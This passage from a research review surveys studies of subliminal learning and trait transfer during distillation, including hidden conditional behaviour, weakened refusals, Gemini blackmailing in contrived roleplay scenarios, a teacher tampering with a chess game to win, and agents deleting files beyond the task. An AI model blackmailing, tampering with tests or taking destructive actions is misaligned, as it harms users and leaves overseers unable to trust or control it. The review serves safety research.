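Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this over many training steps. They used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher, saw only random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then recognized 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

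The student's updates helped slightly with digit recognition on 78% of the steps. The average cosine similarity between the update and the direction that would best improve digit recognition was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small helpful component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. A small component in a consistent direction was therefore enough to transfer the skill.

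Zhang and Chen found two limits on this transfer in similar networks. It weakened when the teacher had moved too far from the starting point for the theorem's reasoning to hold. It also depended on how much of the teacher's change showed in the outputs the student matched. In one experiment, the teacher learned to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, and the student matched only its outputs for handwritten digits. A narrow, fully connected network picked up 41% of the teacher's confusion, but two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, picked up essentially none.

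### Linked tokens and divergence tokens

The theorem doesn't specify what in the numbers carries the preference. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposed an early explanation. A language model represents tens of thousands of tokens in only a few thousand internal dimensions, so it can't adjust every token's probability independently. Raising the probability of "owl" also slightly raises that of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher told to love owls would then write "087" a little more often, and a student that learned to write "087" more often would also become more likely to say "owl".

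Zur and colleagues tested the link without training. They told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, and the share of answers naming cats as its favorite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for seven. The numbers linked to an animal also usually appeared more often in lists from the teacher for that animal than in lists from other teachers.

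However, linked tokens can't be the whole explanation. They usually have low probability, so Zur and colleagues repeated the number experiment with GPT-4.1 nano but kept the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. The student's rate of choosing owls fell from 60% to about 28%, which is still a substantial effect. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that linked tokens help preferences transfer through numbers but are not the main cause.

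Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained students only on tokens that were not linked to the trait, and the preference still transferred. They traced the transfer to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. After "412, 5", for instance, an owl-loving teacher might continue with 33 and a cat-loving one with 87. At most other positions, the two would agree. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left divergence tokens out of the training loss.

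Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain why learning to write 33 instead of 87 makes a model name owls.

### A steering vector in the numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They calculated two vectors from the models' internal activations on number requests:

- The teacher vector is the average difference between the original model's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt.
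- The student vector is the average difference between the student's activations and the original model's, both with a neutral prompt.

The two vectors became steadily more similar during training. For a control student that learned from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

To find out whether the vectors cause the transfer, Blank and colleagues tested whether each was sufficient to produce the trait and necessary for it:

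| Vector | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher vector | The original model wrote numbers with the vector added and no trait prompt, and its student acquired the trait | The prompted teacher wrote numbers with the vector removed, and nearly all of the transfer disappeared |
| Student vector | The untrained model showed the trait once the vector was added | Resetting the student's activations along the vector removed more than half of the trait |

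The last result is weaker than the others. Adding the student vector to the untrained Qwen model didn't fully reproduce the trained student's preference for cats, so Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector accounts for the whole effect.

In their account, a steering vector for owls makes the model talk about owls and also shifts the probabilities of unrelated tokens in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of owls from the data but leaves the shifts in unrelated tokens. Learning the vector helps the student predict the numbers, so the student learns it and acquires the preference for owls too. In another model, a vector for the same concept has different side effects, so learning it doesn't help that model predict the numbers. For example, the vectors that Blank and colleagues extracted from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists.

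If this is right, a trait should transfer only if its vector can produce it. Across 16 animals, how well a vector steered the original model correlated at 0.75 with how often the student later named the animal. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and those preferences didn't transfer. The peacock vector steered well, but the student needed more training to learn that preference, which was absent after two passes through the data and present after ten.

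A correlation like this can have other causes. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared 102 teachers that all preferred dogs and found a similar correlation of 0.80 between steering and transfer. But the strength of each teacher's preference for dogs predicted transfer slightly better, at 0.86.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how each teacher's data changed the student's preference for 30 traits. In 75% of 900 cases, the trait that gained the most was not the teacher's own, but it was often closely related. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald. The effects of adding the teacher's vector to the original model correlated with these patterns at 0.35 to 0.81, depending on the setting. The correlations for two measures based on linked tokens were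 at most 0.44 and often close to zero.

Blank and colleagues also replaced the trait prompt with steering vectors they chose, including random ones. The students learned even the random vectors. Their activations shifted in the same direction as the steered teacher's, and they became better at predicting the teacher's text. They showed no recognizable trait, because a random direction has no particular meaning. A student can therefore take on a change from its teacher that no test of its preferences would reveal. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a vector reconstructed from a steered teacher's number lists closely resembled the one used to steer it.

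Liu and colleagues studied how such a faint signal builds up. For each number list, they calculated the gap between its log probability under the trait prompt and under neutral prompts. The average gap is the KL divergence between the prompted and unprompted teacher, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the numbers at all. The gap only weakly predicted how one list would affect the student in a single step, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. They then sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between the gap and the student's movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over groups removes noise, which explains some of the increase, but the result fits the small, consistent push in the digit experiment.

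### Skills that a single vector can't reproduce

A preference for owls is simple enough to put in a prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complex traits also transfer. They generated a small random neural network that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples until the teacher predicted 92% of the variation in the outputs. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary requests, with all digits removed. A student trained on this text predicted 38% of the variation, more than the 27% that the best linear formula achieves.

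To see whether a steering vector could do the same, the researchers searched for the one that most improved the untrained model on this task. On inputs in the familiar range, it explained 39% of the variation, as much as the student did. Outside that range, it explained only 11%, while the student explained 29%. On letter counting, the best vector raised accuracy from 27% to 49%, and the best student reached 60%. A single vector applied at one layer therefore doesn't capture everything that can be passed on this way.

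The random-network skill transferred only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer with four numbers, but the numbers were no better than guesses. Letter counting did transfer through text alone.

Conditional behavior can transfer as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French if a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number lists. The student trained on those lists answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. A tester who used no women's names would have missed the change.

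### Rank, optimizer and prompt

Most of these experiments train the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and a lower rank allows fewer independent changes.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer rises and then falls as the rank increases. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. There was no effect for dolphins at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in any of three models, although a weaker form of the steering vector could still appear.

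Subliminal learning also occurred in the digit students, where training updated all of the weights, so Nief and colleagues' conclusion that it is an artifact of LoRA is too broad for neural networks in general. For language models, full fine-tuning seems to offer some protection, but other learning rates or more data might change the result.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the optimizer used in most language-model training, rescales each weight's changes by the usual size of its gradients. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the trait transferred with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when both fitted the numbers about equally well. A small share of the weights had very large gradients, which masked the trait's faint signal. When they froze the tenth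 of the weights with the largest gradients, plain gradient descent with a uniform step size transferred the trait too. Another group reported transfer with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce it.

Even when a trait has transferred, it may appear only under the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, then tested them with different system prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that mention wolves for students trained at rank 32. The rate before training was 8.9%.

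| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

For cats and eagles, the researchers traced the effect largely to one word in the system prompt, "Qwen". Most of the effect disappeared when they switched the adapter off only at that word, and most of it remained when they switched the adapter on only there. As with inoculation prompting, a student that seems unaffected under one prompt may behave differently under another.

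### How much of the change transfers

Favorite animals are convenient to measure but harmless. König and colleagues measured how far weakened refusals pass from steered teachers to students through answers to harmless questions. Their transfer ratio of 0.61 was for Qwen2.5 under the strongest steering, and Llama-2 gave lower ratios. The table gives the number of harmful requests fulfilled out of 100:

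| Steering | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | | 4 | 6 | |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | −0.08 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 0.07 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 0.25 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

Transfer rises steadily in Qwen2.5 but has a threshold in Llama-2, where a teacher that fulfilled 45 harmful requests produced a student that fulfilled only five. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's safety training resists the change up to a point, but they didn't test this. Llama-2's figure of 0.32 is less reliable than the 0.25 above it, because 19% of the teacher's outputs under the strongest steering were degenerate.

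These students learned from ordinary answers, which can reveal a trait in more ways than numbers can. A teacher steered away from refusing might add fewer warnings to harmless advice. The researchers removed only failed and repetitive answers, so some of the transfer may have come from visible differences in style. They also had no control teacher steered in a random direction, so they can't rule out that any strong disturbance to the teacher would have weakened the students' refusals.

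Dubiński and colleagues included such a control in an experiment with numbers. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where it could win only by tampering with the game. The steered teacher attempted to cheat in every game, while the unmodified model did so in 10.9%. Students trained on the steered teacher's numbers attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3%, so the transfer ratio is at least (58.3 − 7.3)/(100 − 10.9), or 0.57. The ratio was only 0.25 in one version of the letter-counting experiment, where the teacher improved from 27.3% to 97.6% and the student reached 44.1%, against 26.6% for its control.

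### Uneven replications

No one can repeat the main experiment exactly, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-4.1 fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used. In September 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues reported results for three open models. Qwen2.5-7B largely reproduced the published pattern. Gemma-3-4B showed a smaller effect, and Ministral-8B showed almost none for any trait they tried. The researchers don't know why Ministral differs.

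Transfer depended on the trait as much as on the model. Qwen named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06% of answers after neutral training and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Trump. But after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers, it named those animals less often than the control did. The training also disrupted Qwen's answers in general. In the animal experiments, the share of answers that simply named an animal, as requested, fell from about 99% to about 50%.

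Results conflict even for the same model. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Blank and colleagues found it using LoRA and an adaptive optimizer. Nief and colleagues also report that the effect's strength varies more between sets of numbers from the same teacher than between training runs on the same set. A negative result from a single set is therefore weak evidence.

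The kind of data restricts transfer less. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) transferred animal preferences through all eight new training tasks it tried. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found transfer in models that also process images, again with large differences between traits. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, chess moves also transferred preferences, though generally less well than numbers. One-digit numbers transferred the preference more strongly than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite because shorter numbers give the teacher fewer options. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher faithfully paraphrased ordinary text, and two of five animal preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not measurably.

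### Selecting data instead of generating it

A trait can also enter a student through text that no teacher with that trait wrote. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), Aden-Ali and colleagues select examples from an existing dataset of preferences, where each question comes with a better and a worse answer. They score each pair by how much a trait prompt would change a model's preference between the answers:

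score = log(better / worse, with prompt) − log(better / worse, without prompt)

A pair's score is how much the prompt increases the log of the ratio between the model's probabilities for the better and worse answers. If the better answer is three times as probable as the worse one without the prompt and six times as probable with it, the score is log 6 − log 3, or 0.69. The researchers adjust the scores for answer length, keep the highest-scoring pairs, and train a student to prefer the better answer in each. The student then behaves somewhat as if it had the prompt, though every pair comes from the original dataset. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this also works when the student is a different model from the one that scored the pairs.

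The result depends on the dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduced it on one preference dataset. On another, selecting pairs to make a student more sycophantic raised its sycophancy by less than 3% compared with selecting them at random.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. A program generated lists of uniformly random numbers, and the researchers estimated how training on each number would change a small Llama model's likelihood of naming elephants as its favorite animal. They then trained the model on those lists but left out of the loss the 27% of numbers estimated to reduce that likelihood most. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Leaving out the numbers estimated to increase the likelihood most reduced the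 share to about zero, and leaving out numbers chosen at random made little difference.

The influence was spread across many numbers. Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers by their estimated effect, divided them into tenths and left out one tenth at a time. The share of answers naming elephants rose steadily from 1% to 50% along the ranking. The numbers that worked best also differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe from different random starting weights.

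## Do teacher traits pass on in ordinary distillation, and does filtering stop them?

Traits often pass from teacher to student in ordinary distillation, even between models from different companies, and filtering the training data usually doesn't stop them. In experiments on Google's Gemini models, deleting the prompts most closely tied to a trait had almost no effect, but keeping them and using another model's answers removed the trait. On-policy distillation isn't a reliable remedy, because a trait can pass even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores it.

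### Three traits in Gemini

After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. If another model wrote the answers, this is off-policy distillation. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the finished Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model scored about the same on tests of refusals, reward hacking and other safety-relevant behavior, so later reinforcement learning had apparently changed little. The paper doesn't extend this finding to other companies' models.

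In June 2026, the same team at Google DeepMind investigated where three of Gemini's traits come from, and why filtering the fine-tuning data often fails to remove such traits:

- Date confusion: when Gemini summarizes a document dated 2026, it sometimes doubts that the year is really 2026. The test had 800 such prompts.
- Blackmail: in a highly contrived scenario that offers the opportunity, Gemini often resorts to blackmail.
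- Negative emotion: when a user keeps telling Gemini that it is wrong, it expresses distress, which a second model rates from 0 to 10.

The researchers trained several copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, but with different answers. They picked the prompts at random from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show these traits. One copy learned from the original answers in that data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The others learned from new answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

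Date confusion and blackmail persisted in models trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in those trained on the original Olmo answers. Only the answers differed, so they must be the main cause. Lower ability doesn't explain the blackmail result, because the model trained on Olmo answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the others. Across teachers, students generally showed more of a trait if their teacher did, but the levels didn't match closely. Students showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail.

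Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the Olmo prompts replaced Gemini's own, and it hardly depended on which teacher answered them. It may come from Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts, or from frustrated answers that only those prompts produce.

### Dropping prompts and replacing answers

Google DeepMind then looked for the prompts responsible. In 734 of the 10,000, the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date, and in 540 one of the two answers involved roleplay. The date prompts turned out to control date confusion, and the roleplay prompts controlled blackmail:

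| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Still present |

When the researchers dropped the 734 date prompts, none of the remaining 9,266 Gemini answers showed how to treat a date. The student apparently handled dates in a way that fit the rest of its training. When the training data instead included Olmo's answers to those prompts, the student had 734 examples of an assistant that handled dates differently.

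The link between blackmail and roleplay isn't obvious in advance. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, so a student that learns to play roles also learns to blackmail. The rate of blackmail also changed with nearly every other set of prompts they tried. One set contained only 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, for which either Gemini's or Olmo's answer was a refusal. Training on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to increase blackmail.

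The researchers considered several reasons why a trait might survive filtering:

| Possible reason | Evidence for date confusion and blackmail |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild versions of the trait | Still possible |
| The remaining answers fit the kind of assistant that would have the trait | Still possible |
| The answers teach the model that it is Gemini, and it knows from pretraining how Gemini behaves | Less likely in its simplest form, because the three traits respond differently to a change of teacher |
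| Subliminal learning | Less likely, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights |
| The prompts or pretraining cause the trait, whatever the answers are | Not the main cause, because changing only the answers changed the trait |

They also mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini answers. A handful of decisive examples is therefore unlikely to cause either trait.

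Filtering fails in a similar way with open models. Gemma 4 31B blackmails in nearly every run of a comparable scenario, and Nemotron 3 Super does so in about 5%. After training on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, Nemotron blackmailed in 26% of runs. Removing the 844 roleplay prompts from the training data left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, lowered it to 9%. The behavior doesn't always transfer; a smaller Qwen model hardly ever blackmailed after training on Gemma's answers.

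Censorship is a starker example. A small Llama model trained on a Qwen model's answers denied about 35% of well-documented facts on topics that China censors, compared with 1% before training and 44% for its teacher. Only 4 of the 20,000 training examples were about such topics, and a filter had removed those. Adding 660 prompts about China, with answers from a more honest model, reduced the denials to about 5%.

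### Attitudes to harm in science answers

Tang and Yen used training data that gave a trait little chance to show. They made two teachers by training Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% risk of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to wait until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to go ahead. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only questions that every teacher could answer, and trained students on the correct answers.

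The test put each model in charge of a business decision with a stated risk to people. In one case, faster delivery routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-accepting teacher chose the safer option in 24.9% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding one in 56.3%. The table gives the same percentage for the students:

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
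|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.0 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.0 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The gap between each pair of students is 0.88 times the gap between their teachers for Qwen2.5, 0.48 times for Ministral and 0.75 times for Granite. Qwen2.5 is an older model from the company that made the teachers, while Ministral and Granite come from other companies.

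Ministral and Granite became slightly more careful even after distillation from the harm-accepting teacher, because distillation from any version of Qwen3 pushed them in that direction. A developer who compared these students only with the same models before distillation would have concluded that the teacher was harmless. Standard refusal tests would not have revealed the problem either, since they showed no consistent difference between students of the two teachers.

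Transfer was weaker from a second pair of teachers, made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These teachers differed by 26.8 points, and their students differed by about 14 points for Qwen2.5, 6 for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite. Tang and Yen don't know why. How closely the student is related to the teacher doesn't seem to be the deciding factor, because Ministral comes from the same company as these teachers, yet its students differed less than Qwen2.5's.

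### Masking, paraphrasing and later safety training

To find what carried the attitude, Tang and Yen identified the divergence tokens, where the two teachers' next words would differ. These made up about 2% of the text. None of the forty most common ones for either teacher concerned harm or safety. The word "how", for example, was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's. The researchers then retrained the students with these positions left out of the loss:

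| Positions left out | Gap between Qwen2.5 students (points) | Gap between Granite students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random positions, same number | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

The result for Granite is convincing because two repeats of its ordinary training with other random seeds gave gaps of 18.6 and 16.7 points, both well above 9.5. For Qwen2.5, the repeats gave 18.7 and 23.2, so the drop to 19.6 could be chance. A significant gap remained even in Granite, whereas leaving out divergence tokens had removed the effect in the number experiments.

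Paraphrasing the teachers' answers did not remove the gap either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite all the answers, then trained every student on every rewritten set. In all nine pairings of student and paraphraser, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained the more careful one. The size of the gap varied a lot. For Granite students, it was 22 points with Qwen2.5's paraphrases and 7 with Granite's own. The paraphraser can also affect how careful the student becomes. With Ministral's paraphrases, Qwen2.5 became less careful than it was before training, whichever teacher had written the original answers.

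Later safety training had mixed results. After preference training on pairs of safer and less safe answers, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student chose the safer option in 65.5% of scenarios, up from 28.0%. The unmodified teacher's Granite student also improved, from 44.7% to 72.5%, so the gap between them shrank from 17 points to 7. The gap between the Qwen2.5 students barely shrank, from 15 points to 13. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers backfired, and all four students then chose the safer option in less than 8% of scenarios.

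Changing which teacher wrote the answers worked better, as it had for Gemini. When half of the answers came from the unmodified teacher and half from the harm-accepting teacher, Qwen2.5 was about as careful as if all of them had come from the unmodified teacher. For Granite, three quarters of the answers had to come from the unmodified teacher to get the same result.

### Agents that delete files

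An AI agent acts through software tools, so an inherited habit can do direct damage. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model on 150 tasks where deleting a file or account was the right response. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion, such as reading files or generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "purge" or "clean". They trained the student, a fresh copy of the original Llama model, on the remaining plans.

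The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder action like archiving it. In a second test, the student could investigate first, and its actions took effect in a simulated system. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one.

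| Student's teacher | First action destructive, single-step test | Something destroyed, multi-step test |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Trained to use reversible tools | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Part of the single-step effect came from distillation in general. All the teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and students that copied this style sometimes picked a destructive action. When the students could investigate before acting, the controls stayed much closer to the original model, but the deleting teacher's student still destroyed something in a third of episodes.

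Individual training runs differed widely from these averages. In the single-step test, three students of the deleting teacher chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8% of trials. When the student was a Qwen model, the average was 25.5%, against 16.2% before training, but one of the three runs ended at 3.6%. The Qwen result is therefore only weak evidence that the habit passes between model families. When a prompt explicitly forbade destruction, the students mostly complied, and the share of trials in which they destroyed something was usually at most 3%.

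Dang and colleagues added a second filter, a language model told to flag any hint of destruction. It caught all five destructive plans in a trial set that contained none of the filtered words. In the actual training data, it flagged one plan out of 1,200, and transfer did not fall.

The filter may itself have passed on some information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, depending on the run, but almost none of the control teachers'. For some prompts, it removed every plan. The remaining data therefore reflected which tasks had led the teacher to delete something, even though every remaining plan was harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models, where the filter removed little.

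### When the teacher only scores

In on-policy distillation, the student never trains on the teacher's text, so one might expect fewer of the teacher's habits to pass. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with teachers that had learned to give harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice. Each student started as a copy of the model from which its teacher was made. Training used 240 harmless prompts on a wide range of topics, and a filter removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text. The table shows the percentage of test answers that were coherent but misaligned:

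| Model | Teacher | Student trained on teacher's text | Student matching teacher's probabilities on that text | Student trained on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than ordinary training on the teacher's text. When the researchers discarded the student's own bad answers before each update, which removed 15% to 20% of the text, the final misalignment rates changed by less than a percentage point. So the training wasn't simply reinforcing those answers.

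Askin and colleagues also tested the effect of the teacher's probabilities separately from that of the text. In one experiment, the teacher had been trained as a harmful medical tutor, but a model trained to write harmful sports summaries wrote the answers. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities on those answers was misaligned in 61.5% of medical tutoring tests. When the sports model was the teacher and the medical model wrote the answers, the figure was 5.0%. In Llama, misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3% when misaligned students learned to match an aligned teacher's probabilities on the same answers that had made them misaligned.

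The training text still affects how much of the trait passes on. On-policy distillation made Llama misaligned in 67.2% of tests with the varied prompts but 24.5% with competition mathematics problems, although the mathematics problems gave it six times as many answers to learn from. The original model was misaligned in 6.7% of tests.

Subliminal learning could explain the transfer, because these students shared a starting model with their teachers. It is a less likely explanation for Tang and Yen's on-policy experiment, in which their Qwen3 teachers scored text written by Qwen2.5 and Granite students. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5 chose the safer option in 28.4% of scenarios after training with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. Granite chose it in 33.4% and 42.5%, respectively. These gaps are less than half as large as those from training on the teachers'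 text, but the on-policy training also used a learning rate ten times lower, so the comparison doesn't show that on-policy distillation is safer.

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) told a Llama teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into a smaller Llama model in four ways, combining student-written or teacher-written text with forward or reverse KL. The student largely kept to English when it trained on its own text with reverse KL. In the other three cases, it switched to Spanish almost completely.

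Piskorz and colleagues suggest that once the student has begun an answer in English, the teacher also predicts more English, despite its instruction. The student must then learn Spanish mainly from the first few words, where reverse KL gives a very weak gradient. Suppose the teacher would start in Spanish 95% of the time and the student 0.01% of the time. The forward KL gradient on the student's score for Spanish is the difference between these probabilities, about 0.95. The reverse KL gradient is weighted by the student's probability and is about 0.001.

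This probably explains why an attitude to harm can pass through on-policy distillation when Spanish doesn't. Tang and Yen's teachers differed mostly over ordinary words that every student already uses, so their scores could change the student's choices throughout an answer. On-policy distillation with reverse KL may therefore block habits that the student would almost never show on its own, but it does little to prevent a shift in something the student already does.

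### Why a shared starting model isn't always necessary

In the number experiments, traits passed on mainly when teacher and student were the same model, yet Granite acquired an attitude to harm from Qwen3, a different model. The most likely reason is that ordinary answers can convey a trait through their meaning, whereas number lists rely on associations specific to one model. A written answer can show how readily the teacher plays a role, or whether it investigates a problem before acting. Any capable language model can learn such a pattern and apply it elsewhere, and a filter for blackmail or deletion would not target it.

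Askin and colleagues' mathematics result fits this explanation, since solving an equation gives a model little opportunity to express an attitude. Tang and Yen's science answers fit it less well, because they were correct and seldom concerned risk. It is also hard to see what the placement of "how" could reveal about a model's willingness to harm people.

The attitude could have survived paraphrasing whether it depended on exact words or on meaning. New wording should destroy a signal that depends on exact words and preserve one that depends on meaning, but Qwen2.5's paraphrases kept more than 90% of the words from the original divergence positions, and about two thirds of those words were divergence tokens again in the new text.

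## What does a student leave behind even when its outputs match the teacher's?

A student that starts from random weights can leave behind capabilities that its teacher still has but no longer shows, while one that starts as a copy of a capable model tends to keep them, even if its outputs match the teacher's just as closely. Students can also leave behind things developers want to keep, as when students of safety-trained models refuse fewer harmful requests than their teachers do, which happens often.

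### Testing whether a capability is gone

Developers sometimes want a model to lose a capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Unlearning methods train the finished model to do badly on that subject while staying good at everything else. They need only a small set of labeled examples, whereas removing the subject from the training data means checking all the data and retraining from scratch.

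After unlearning, a model may still have a capability but not show it. Researchers test for this by briefly training the model on the unwanted subject. If it regains the capability much faster than a model without the capability would learn it, much of the capability was still in the weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran this test on a small language model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the capability to remove. They also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design, only on English. They then distilled the oracle into two students, one that started from the bilingual model's weights and one that started from random weights. They trained both to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on English and Korean text, and both came very close.

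Neither student's outputs showed knowledge of Korean. The researchers then trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and judged each model by the one that taught it Korean fastest. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

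An unlearning method that only adjusts outputs can at best match the oracle's outputs, so this result suggests a limit on all such methods.

A hypothetical model with two weights shows how a capability can stay hidden. Its skill at Korean is the product of a "knowledge" weight, which starts at 3, and a "gate" weight, which starts at 1. If gradient descent trains the product down to 0 in small steps, the gate ends at 0 but knowledge is still about 2.8. A random model might have knowledge at 0.1 and the gate at 0. Both models have a skill of 0, but when relearning starts, skill grows at a rate proportional to the square of the knowledge weight, so it grows about 800 times as fast in the first model.

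### Unlearning first, then distilling

Developers don't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues made their teachers with ordinary unlearning methods and distilled each into a randomly initialized student of the same size. One method trains the model, on unwanted text, to give every possible next token the same probability. In the arithmetic experiment, this method cut accuracy from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

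The students were distilled on the original training data, which nobody had to label. The data included Korean text, but the teacher's predictions on it were useless, so the students had little to learn from them. The distilled students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. Their resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. Another unlearning method left its arithmetic teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 7% on multiplication and division, and the student distilled from that teacher was less resistant.

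Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, which damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

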